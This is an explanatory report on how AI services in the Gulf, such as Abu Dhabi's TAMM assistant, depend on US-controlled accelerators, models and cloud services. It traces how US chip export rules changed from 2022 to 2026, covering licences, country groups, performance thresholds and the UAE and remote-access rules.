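# How AI systems in third countries keep running under successive chip export restrictions

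## What an AI system needs from abroad and how export rules reach it

In the Gulf states and most other third countries (countries other than the United States and China), most AI systems run on chips that American companies design. These chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, and Nvidia dominates the market for them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may receive the most powerful ones. China is the main target, but the rules also cover many countries through which chips might reach China, and the United States has repeatedly changed the terms for those countries.

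When the United States tightens its export rules, the chips already installed in a data centre in Abu Dhabi keep working. But the next delivery may need a licence, a replacement part may take months to arrive, or a model that the operator's software depends on may become unavailable. Operators and governments therefore adopt hedges, measures taken in advance to limit the harm if supply is restricted. They sign supply agreements, buy from other chipmakers or switch to models that they can run themselves. Even a single chatbot relies on many foreign supplies, and the value of a hedge depends on which ones a system uses.

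### The supplies behind one chatbot

TAMM is the app through which the emirate of Abu Dhabi offers its government services. It has about 950 services, from traffic fines to marriage licences, and serves 2.5 million citizens, residents and businesses, according to Welsch's *Consider it done*, an article for Microsoft. An AI assistant in the app answers questions in several languages. The emirate has since added TAMM AutoGov, which handles licence renewals and medical appointments without waiting for the user to ask, according to the Department of Government Enablement's *2025 DGE highlights*.

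To answer questions, TAMM's assistant uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and Compass 2.0, a platform from the Emirati AI company G42. Compass gives access to several models, including the Arabic model JAIS and OpenAI's GPT-4. Each model consists of weights, the billions of numbers set during training. According to Core42's *How Abu Dhabi is Reimagining Government with AI* (2026), the department behind TAMM runs its systems on the Sovereign Public Cloud of Core42, a G42 company. In a statement published by the Department of Government Enablement, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described that cloud as "powered by Azure", which means it depends on an American company's platform.

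Welsch does not name the chips that serve TAMM, but Microsoft gave figures for the chips in its UAE data centres in November 2025. Under licences from the Biden administration, it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a 2020 model, in a mix of A100s and later H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved newer GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Microsoft uses these chips to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and its own teams.

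An accelerator is of little use alone. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists five other types of chip that work with the 72 Rubin accelerators in Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72: a general-purpose processor, a switch linking the accelerators, a network adapter, a data-processing unit and an Ethernet switch. Each accelerator package also holds 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in eight stacks. Nvidia describes the processors, networking, software, power delivery and cooling as a single system. This integration helps performance but makes it hard for an operator to replace a failed part with another company's.

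The hardware needs firmware, which is code stored in the devices, and drivers, which let the operating system use the devices. CUDA, Nvidia's programming framework, runs on top of these. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of Nvidia's success to CUDA and its libraries, which it rates ahead of the equivalents from AMD and Intel. AI systems also need people to keep them working. Microsoft had almost 1,000 staff in the UAE, nearly 100 of them engineers.

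### Training and inference

TAMM's assistant runs models that other organisations have trained. Training means feeding a model enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its predictions. For a large model, thousands of accelerators work together for weeks or months, constantly exchanging results. Training produces a file of weights, and inference means loading that file and using it to answer a request. One request occupies a few accelerators for seconds, but a public service receives requests continuously.

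If chips do not arrive, training suffers first. The developer has to wait, train a smaller model or rent a cluster elsewhere. A cluster half the planned size takes roughly twice as long to do the same training run. Users of the existing model notice nothing until rival models are clearly better, which perhaps takes a year. Inference declines more gradually. The installed chips keep serving users, but demand grows and broken chips are not replaced.

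Losing access to a cloud or a model, by contrast, disrupts a running service more than a training run. A chatbot stops as soon as it loses its model, whereas a training run can usually resume from a saved copy with some lost time.

Inference also depends heavily on memory, because a language model repeatedly reads its weights from memory as it generates text. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Older chips may therefore fall behind newer ones more slowly in inference than in arithmetic performance.

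### Licences, exceptions and Country Groups

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American rules on exporting commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and administers them. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on its classification, destination, user and use. Accelerators above certain performance limits are classified as 3A090, and computers containing them as 4A090.

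The goods also remain under American jurisdiction after they leave the United States. Sending a server from Texas to Dubai is an export. Sending it on from Dubai to Doha is a reexport, and selling it to another company in Dubai is an in-country transfer. Each can require its own licence, even if no American takes part in the later sale.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into Country Groups. Group D contains countries of concern, with a numbered column for each type of concern, such as D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain closer partners. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence to export advanced accelerators to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. This included the UAE, which was in D:4. The stated policy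 for such countries was a presumption of approval, but operators evidently could not rely on it, since Microsoft describes itself as one of the few companies to secure licences for the UAE in those years.

A licence exception lets exporters ship goods without applying for a licence if they meet its conditions. The GBS exception covers certain goods going to countries in Group B, which also included the UAE. The 2023 entry for accelerators excluded them from GBS. Another exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, lets exporters send specified chips to countries in Groups D:1 and D:4 without notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to the bureau's introduction of the exception.

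The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5 in July 2026. The move would ordinarily have ended the licence requirement for accelerators, but BIS kept it except where the final recipient and every end user are UAE government agencies or companies on an approved list. Government-owned corporations and contractors do not count as agencies. *Department of Commerce upgrades the UAE to favorable export control status*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, names G42 and Core42 as the approved Emirati companies and notes that their status lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. TAMM's cloud supplier can therefore receive accelerators without a licence, but only while that status lasts.

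According to the July rule, the EAR also require a licence worldwide for the most powerful accelerators, but BIS enforces this requirement only for some destinations and for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. Other buyers rely on enforcement guidance, which BIS can revise without amending the regulation.

### How the rules measure a chip

The limits in 3A090 rest on total processing performance, or TPP:

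TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The 2 in the formula is there because manufacturers count each of these as two operations. In practice, one can multiply the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation excludes the speed-up some chips gain by skipping zeros (sparsity).

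A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter category, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres. Another category, 3A090.b, covers some less powerful chips.

Nvidia's P100, from 2016, performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Its TPP at that precision is 19 × 16 = 304, about a sixteenth of the main limit.

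NVIDIA lists a data centre of 40,000 chips of its current Rubin accelerator with a combined 8-bit training speed of 700 exaFLOPS. That is 17,500 trillion operations per second for each chip, so the TPP is 17,500 × 8 = 140,000, about 29 times the limit. The 4-bit training speed in Tom's Hardware gives the same TPP, 35,000 × 4 = 140,000. The 16-bit speed per chip in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives only 64,000, so the lower precisions determine the chip's TPP. These calculations assume that the training speeds don't rely on sparsity. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference, which would raise the TPP to 200,000 if BIS accepted that figure in the same way.

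Licence applicants add up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips in an application, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. A full rack of 72 Rubin chips has a combined TPP of about 10 million. However, TPP leaves out memory, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, so two chips with the same TPP can differ a good deal in how well they run a chatbot.

### Why American law covers a chip from Taiwan

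Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. A finished chip could go from Taiwan to the Gulf without entering American territory. The foreign direct product rule brings it under the EAR all the same. The version for advanced chips, in the November 2024 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, works in three steps:

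1. **How the chip came about.** Either the chip is the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or it comes from a plant that is itself a product of listed American technology. One essential piece of production or testing equipment is enough to qualify the plant.
2. **What the chip is.** It has to fall under 3A090 or one of the related classifications.
3. **Where the chip is going.** The seller has to know that it is bound for a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country outside A:5 and A:6, or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever that company operates.

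The UAE was still in D:4 on that date, so an Nvidia accelerator shipped there from Taiwan met all three conditions. The test does not depend on the designer's nationality, so a European or Asian accelerator can also meet it if its makers used American design software or factory equipment. This limits what a buyer gains by avoiding American brands.

### Which supplies American law can reach

Later rules extended the controls beyond chips and servers. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory and clarified how it treats software keys, the codes that unlock a program. In January 2025, the bureau issued a rule that created a classification for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It announced that May that it was rescinding the rule.

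Closed models came under export controls again in June 2026. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

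For a chatbot like TAMM's, the reach of American law looks like this:

| Supply | How American law reaches it |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | As 3A090 items, and through the foreign direct product rule when a foreign factory makes them |
| Memory | As a separate item if sold as high-bandwidth memory; inside an accelerator package, through the accelerator's classification |
| Servers | As 4A090 items if they contain even one chip at or above the 3A090.a limits |
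| Networking | Through an older entry for equipment that pools computers over fast links; ordinary network adapters fall outside that entry |
| Spare parts | Fully for a replacement accelerator or a board carrying one; much more lightly for a fan or power supply |
| Firmware and drivers | Through software entries tied to controlled chips, including some for encryption software |
| Model weights | By order or licence requirement for closed models; published weights generally fall outside the EAR |
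| Cloud services | Through the provider, its chips and its models, with separate rules for remote access |
| Engineers | Through controls on the technical knowledge they pass on, and on some support by Americans wherever they work |

The EAR also forbid anyone to service an item that a seller exported in violation of the rules, so a flaw in the original sale can leave a machine without maintenance years later. These controls largely do not cover local electricity, the building, the skills of local staff, or any open-weight model (one with published weights) that the operator has already downloaded.

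### Four levels of continuity

"The system kept running" can mean any of four very different levels of continuity, and a hedge that protects one may protect none of the others.

**Service** means that current users keep getting answers. If a ministry had built its chatbot on one of the two Anthropic models that became unavailable in June 2026, the chatbot would have failed overnight. But the ministry's own accelerators would still have worked, its orders for more would have remained valid, and it could have run other new models at the usual cost for the same public purpose.

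**Growth** means that capacity rises with demand. Microsoft reported that 59.4 per cent of the UAE's population used generative AI, and said its difficulty there was keeping up with demand. If a licence for additional servers stalled, TAMM could keep serving its existing users on modern chips, with current models and under the same control, but the department would have to delay new features or let users wait longer.

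An operator can have plenty of chips and still lose **currency**, the ability to run new models at competitive cost. For example, an operator that can buy unlimited four-year-old accelerators, but nothing newer, can serve every user and expand at will. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, however, 16-bit performance rises about sevenfold in four years while the price less than doubles, so a competitor with new chips gets roughly four times as much arithmetic for its money. Models designed for 4-bit numbers widen the gap, because Nvidia's chips have handled that format natively only since 2024.

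**Purpose** means the system still serves its original aim. Abu Dhabi could move TAMM to an American company's data centre abroad and get ample capacity and the newest models at a good price. Residents might notice no difference, but the government would have given up the local control that led it to choose a sovereign cloud.

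## How the rules on chip deliveries changed from 2022 to 2026

Suppose a private company in Abu Dhabi wanted to buy 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. In October 2022 its supplier could ship them without an American licence. From November 2023 the same order needed one. A January 2025 rule would have waived the licence for an order that small, but the United States abandoned the rule two days before exporters had to comply. Since July 2026 the company has needed a licence unless the regulations list it by name.

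From 2022 to 2026, the rules tightened for some third countries and loosened for others. They also came to depend more on a buyer's nationality and ownership, so two companies in the same city can now face quite different terms.

### October 2022 and October 2023

BIS issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. It required exporters to get a licence to send advanced accelerators, or computers containing them, to China, and BIS would refuse applications by default. The rule covered a chip only if it was very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links, and sold them in China without a licence.

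Gulf buyers could carry on as before. They had to compete with everyone else for scarce chips, but they needed no permission from Washington.

A year later BIS replaced the link-speed test with the limits on processing performance and performance density that still apply. This brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

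The same rule brought all six Gulf monarchies under the AI chip controls, because the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to Group D:4, a country classification for missile technology. Chip exports to Egypt, Jordan and Vietnam also required licences from then on, while those to Malaysia, Brazil and most of Europe did not.

The supplier of the company in Abu Dhabi therefore had to apply to BIS, identify the end users and wait for a decision. Even though BIS applied a presumption of approval, the company could not tell a customer when the chips would arrive.

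BIS also began requiring exporters to get a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever that company operated. For example, a Chinese cloud company could no longer avoid the licence requirement by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced accelerators everywhere in the world and then relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three tiers of countries:

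- **Close partners.** Eighteen partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could import chips with few restrictions.
- **Most other countries.** Each had a cap on the computing power it could import. This tier included all six Gulf monarchies, but also Switzerland, Poland, India, Singapore and Brazil.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau.** BIS would normally refuse licences, as it already did for China.

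The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each.

A Gulf buyer would have had four ways to obtain chips. It could order chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting towards the national cap. It could apply for a licence within the cap. If it met strict security standards, it could apply to become a national validated end user, with a separate allowance that would reach about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. It could also rent from an American cloud company with a worldwide authorisation, which could place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

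The order for 1,000 H100s totals 15.8 million TPP, so it would not have needed a licence. The Diffusion Rule was more generous to small buyers in the Gulf than the 2023 rule. Its caps mainly affected those who wanted to build very large data centres, including Abu Dhabi and Riyadh.

None of this came into force in practice. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the changes until 15 May 2025, and with the rest until January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, published when the rule came out. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

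### What non-enforcement left in place

This announcement removed the threat of a cap for Switzerland, Poland and Malaysia, and exporters could keep shipping there without a licence. It returned the Gulf states to the 2023 rule, under which they had needed licences before the Diffusion Rule existed. President Trump was about to visit the Gulf when BIS made the announcement, and many people mistook it for the end of the restrictions on the region.

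The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS enforced it only where the 2023 rule had applied. Some exporters wondered whether the old control on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had lapsed too, because the Diffusion Rule had moved part of it to a different section of the regulations. After a year, BIS confirmed in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that the control still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance also allowed genuine data-centre operators, until further notice, to keep using and servicing the chips they had.

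During the presidential visit, the United States and the UAE agreed on a much larger supply of chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 20 per cent going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The two governments also announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The agreement did not itself license any exports, so suppliers still had to apply for each one, and BIS still had no deadline for deciding.

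### The authorisations of autumn 2025

The first permits under the UAE agreement covered chips for American operators with data centres in the country and excluded G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. At that point, Gulf customers could benefit from the agreement by renting capacity from an American operator such as Microsoft, but the region's own AI companies were still waiting.

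On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Hancock (2026) notes in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that the decision came only hours after the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington. The authorisations carried security and reporting conditions and applied only to these two companies, so other Emirati and Saudi companies still needed their own licences.

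Each authorisation was large compared with what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed. Nvidia rates a GB300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The 35,000 chips for G42 therefore total 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times what the rule would have let the whole UAE import by the end of 2027, excluding imports by companies with validated status.

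### January 2026: a new policy for China

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export some chips to China. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. In December 2025, President Trump had announced that such sales could go ahead if the US government received 25 per cent.

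A Gulf buyer's legal position did not change, because its supplier needed a licence both before and after January. A GB300 has nearly three times the TPP permitted under the new policy for China, so G42 and Humain had authorisation for chips a generation ahead of anything China could apply for.

### How the July 2026 rule works

By the summer of 2026, G42 had received only a first batch of its chips. On 14 July, BIS published a rule that changed the terms for the UAE more than anything since 2023. The rule applied retroactively from 10 July.

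The rule removed the UAE from Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 and put it in A:5, alongside countries such as Germany and Japan. This loosened the restrictions on many goods. Countries in A:5 are eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for a wide range of sensitive goods, and leaving Group D makes several other exceptions easier to use.

For accelerators, the move to A:5 helps only entities on BIS's approved list, and everyone involved in receiving or using the chips must be on it. If G42 received servers for a company not on the list, the exporter would need a licence even though G42 is approved.

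The Federal Register notice sorts the recipients as follows:

| Recipient in the UAE | Accelerators | Other goods under STA | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and armed forces | No licence | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives other notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | None stated |
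| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No | Does not apply |
| All other companies, including state-owned corporations and government contractors | Licence | No | Does not apply |

An American data centre operator can use the STA exception to bring in thermal imaging cameras and other controlled security equipment, but G42 cannot. G42 may therefore have its servers before it has permission for the cameras needed to guard them.

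G42 and Core42 have 270 days from the date the rule took effect to become American companies. If they miss that deadline, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define what becoming an American company involves.

Any other company can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. Once approved, a company no longer needs a licence for each order. Until then, its suppliers have to apply for licences in the usual way.

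Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company that builds AI systems for use under national control, is one of the companies left off the July list. It finalised a large agreement with Nvidia in March 2026, and in August CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported a deployment nearly half the size of G42's authorisation. A company outside the list can evidently still build on a large scale, but unlike its competitor G42, it has to plan around licences.

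The rule sets no limit on the number of chips for companies on the list. It also removes the need for individual licences, along with the conditions attached to them. However, an approved company still needs a licence if a shipment falls under the separate restrictions on certain end uses and end users, including those concerning weapons.

BIS expected the whole rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, including applications for goods other than chips. However, one application can cover thousands of accelerators.

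### Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

None of the UAE's neighbours received the same treatment. As of late August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's country chart, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, did not list Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman in Group A. Each still had two marks in Group D, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for missile technology. The UAE had the same status until July.

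| Country | Group A | Group D | Delivery of advanced accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | A:5 | None | No licence for approved entities; licence for everyone else |
| Saudi Arabia | None | D:3 and D:4 | Licence |
| Qatar | None | D:3 and D:4 | Licence |
| Kuwait | None | D:3 and D:4 | Licence |
| Bahrain | None | D:3 and D:4 | Licence |
| Oman | None | D:3 and D:4 | Licence |

The November 2026 rule kept the licence requirement for D:4 countries, and BIS's summary of it mentions no change of group for any of the five. None of these countries has a list of approved entities either. A Saudi ministry therefore needs a licence for a server that an Emirati ministry can import without one. Humain, whose November 2025 authorisation covers a fixed number of chips, also needs a licence. Even an American cloud company needs a licence to equip a data centre in Riyadh, but not to equip one in Abu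 Dhabi.

This may change. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as a template for other Gulf states, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) predicts that Saudi Arabia and others will ask for a similar arrangement. A buyer in Kuwait still cannot schedule deliveries based on these predictions.

### November 2026: five more countries

On the day BIS published the UAE rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule and would concentrate on other new rules. One of these followed four months later and extended the controls to countries to which deliveries had never needed a licence.

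The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau cites a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be passed on to buyers the United States wants to exclude. The requirement applies despite these countries' favourable positions in the country chart. None of the five is in Group D, and Brazil and Singapore appear in parts of Group A.

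BIS gave companies very little warning of its interim final rule on remote access to GPUs, releasing the text on 16 November and putting it into effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A 30-day grace period covers shipments already on their way that meet certain conditions. A buyer in Malaysia whose chips had not left the supplier had to start again with a licence application. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but it applies in the meantime.

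The licence requirement does not apply if the chips are going to a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. The exporter only has to report such deliveries. Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. A Gulf company that wanted to expand in Malaysia would also need a licence. G42's approval covers only deliveries within the UAE.

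The November rule did three other things that matter for deliveries:

- It formally removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which had remained in the regulations for 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. The requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 now stand on their own again.
- It kept the worldwide reach that the Diffusion Rule had given to the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A Taiwanese-made accelerator can therefore come under American jurisdiction wherever it is going, although jurisdiction alone does not mean that the sale needs a licence.
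- It allowed the Secretary of Commerce to add further countries to the five, in consultation with the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

BIS also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule, impose new licence requirements on them or downgrade their position in the export control system. The United States could therefore withdraw the UAE's place in A:5, and the other Gulf states could find licences harder to obtain.

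A separate part of the rule restricts the use of a data centre's chips over a network (remote access) by companies headquartered in China and other D:5 countries. It can affect deliveries to data centres anywhere in the world, including those of approved entities in the UAE.

In November 2026, members of Congress were pressing to add several chip-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence policy bill, according to Hancock.

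The table shows the rules after each change. "Licence" refers to deliveries of advanced accelerators to ordinary buyers, excluding companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

| Date | China | UAE | Other Gulf monarchies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence, normally refused | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| November 2023 | As before, for more types of chip | Licence, approval presumed | Licence, approval presumed | No licence |
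| January 2025 (Diffusion Rule, never enforced) | Licence, normally refused | National cap; small orders exempt | National cap; small orders exempt | National cap; small orders exempt |
| May 2025 | No change | 2023 licence requirement remains | 2023 licence requirement remains | No licence |
| November 2025 | No change | Up to 35,000 GB300s authorised for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s authorised for Humain in Saudi Arabia | No change |
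| January 2026 | Case-by-case review up to about the level of an H200 | No change | No change | No change |
| July 2026 | No change | No licence for approved entities; licence for others | No change | No change |
| November 2026 | No change to deliveries; new limits on remote access abroad | No change to the approved list | Licence requirement confirmed | Licence, except for US-headquartered companies |

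### Chips sought, authorised and delivered

The rules determine what a supplier may ship, but not how many accelerators actually reached the Gulf. The announcements are a poor guide to that number because they mix annual quotas, three-year plans, upper limits and real shipments.

| | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Sought | 100,000 chips a year | 600,000 chips over three years |
| Authorised, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
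| Authorised since then | Any number without a licence from 10 July 2026, until April 2027 unless BIS extends it | Further chips still need licences |
| Delivered | First batch, which the UAE's ambassador announced on 8 May 2026 without giving a number | Some Blackwell chips in December 2025, number not stated |
| Next steps | More deliveries promised | About 27,000 GPUs, starting in the last quarter of 2026 |

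G42's authorisation covered 35,000 chips, about a third of what it wanted for one year. Humain's covered less than 6 per cent of its three-year plan. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that G42's chips would be enough for the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, but not for the company's larger ambitions.

The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, disclosed at a round table in Washington that the country had received its first batch of advanced chips and that more were on the way, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He added, "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it", referring to American technology.

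It is not entirely clear whose chips these were. Just Security treats them as G42's and says nothing else had reached the company before the July rule. But The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026) describes the shipment as part of a wider national effort that includes Aleria's agreement with Nvidia, so some of the chips may have been for Aleria.

The United States and the UAE published their framework agreement on 15 May 2025, and the Commerce Department gave its authorisation 188 days later. The batch had arrived by 8 May 2026, when the ambassador mentioned it, so the chips took at most 358 days from the agreement and 170 days from the authorisation.

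Humain had a shorter wait. It received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, about seven months after the Gulf deals of May and between 12 and 42 days after its authorisation. A supplier can deliver this quickly when the chips, the permit and the building are all ready. Humain may have received far fewer than 35,000 chips by then.

Several things may explain the longer gap for G42. Just Security describes disputes within the US government and reports that the Commerce Department pressed the UAE to honour its investment pledges before authorising the sales. The war with Iran then disrupted Gulf shipping and construction from early 2026. Even in peacetime, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, according to the same analysis, so builders would still have been finishing the halls during part of the wait for chips.

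The partners announced Stargate UAE, the campus's first large project, in May 2025. They expected its first phase to open in 2026, probably with 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported in December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300s use about 100 megawatts, so these buildings have room for about 70,000. The chips covered by G42's 2025 authorisation would fill half that space. The other chips could come from G42's licence-free purchases or from American operators such as OpenAI and Oracle, which are also on the approved list.

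Humain's latest plan, announced in October 2026, is smaller than its earlier one. The company said it would deploy about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs with up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting with a first phase before the end of the year and moving to large-scale deployments from mid-2027. These chips would use up 77 per cent of the November 2025 authorisation if they all came under it, but Humain may also need new licences, depending on how many chips it has already received.

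An unnamed American customer is to have 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are spread evenly, that leaves roughly 11,000 of the 27,000 GPUs for Humain's other customers, including those in Saudi Arabia. The full 27,000 is 4.5 per cent of the 600,000 that Humain said less than a year earlier it would buy.

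## Rules that affect chips already installed

An accelerator that a UAE data centre installed in 2025 is still subject to the EAR in 2027. The owner may need American permission to rent it to some customers, and the supplier may need permission to replace it or send new firmware. Congress is also close to passing a law that would require exporters to be able to verify where such chips are.

### The November 2026 control on remote access

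Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to any data centre they know will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This is an end-use control, so it depends on the chips' use, whatever country they are in. As with deliveries, the test is whether a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications case by case.

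The control applies above a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. Dividing that by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | 760 |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | 201 |
| Rubin | About 140,000 | 86 |

A full rack of 72 Rubin chips falls just below the threshold, but would exceed it if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted Rubin's faster inference speed. BIS places Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X below 21,000 total processing performance (TPP), so it takes at least 572 of these chips to reach the threshold.

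These numbers are small compared with those of the Gulf projects. Two hundred GB300s are about 0.6 per cent of the 35,000 that the Commerce Department authorised for G42 in 2025. TPP also measures speed rather than use over time, so a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 500 for three years does not.

Operators with several sites may have to add up the computing power across them. The rule treats data centres as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as a unit. A Chinese customer with 120 GB300s at each of two linked sites has 14.4 million TPP, which is over the threshold. The rule is less clear on whether an operator must also combine the computing power of different customers. Its preamble refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so a cautious operator would count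 all its Chinese customers as one.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows each user. The agency does not consider them the same threat to national security.

### Knowledge, later changes and the 90-day deadline

A supplier needs a licence under this control only if it has "knowledge" of the intended use when it ships the chips. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness that such a use is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. Suppliers therefore have good reason to ask data centres who their customers are.

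The control can also take effect years after the sale. The EAR treat a change in an item's end use as an in-country transfer, even if the item stays in the same rack. Suppose a data centre bought its chips to serve Emirati hospitals and later offers a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP. The owner or operator then needs a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even if the owner or operator played no part in the original export. Someone who buys a used cluster therefore takes on the same obligation.

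The obligation also remains when American chips are built into a foreign-made server. The EAR normally exclude foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American content, but reexporters cannot rely on that exclusion here if they know of the restricted use.

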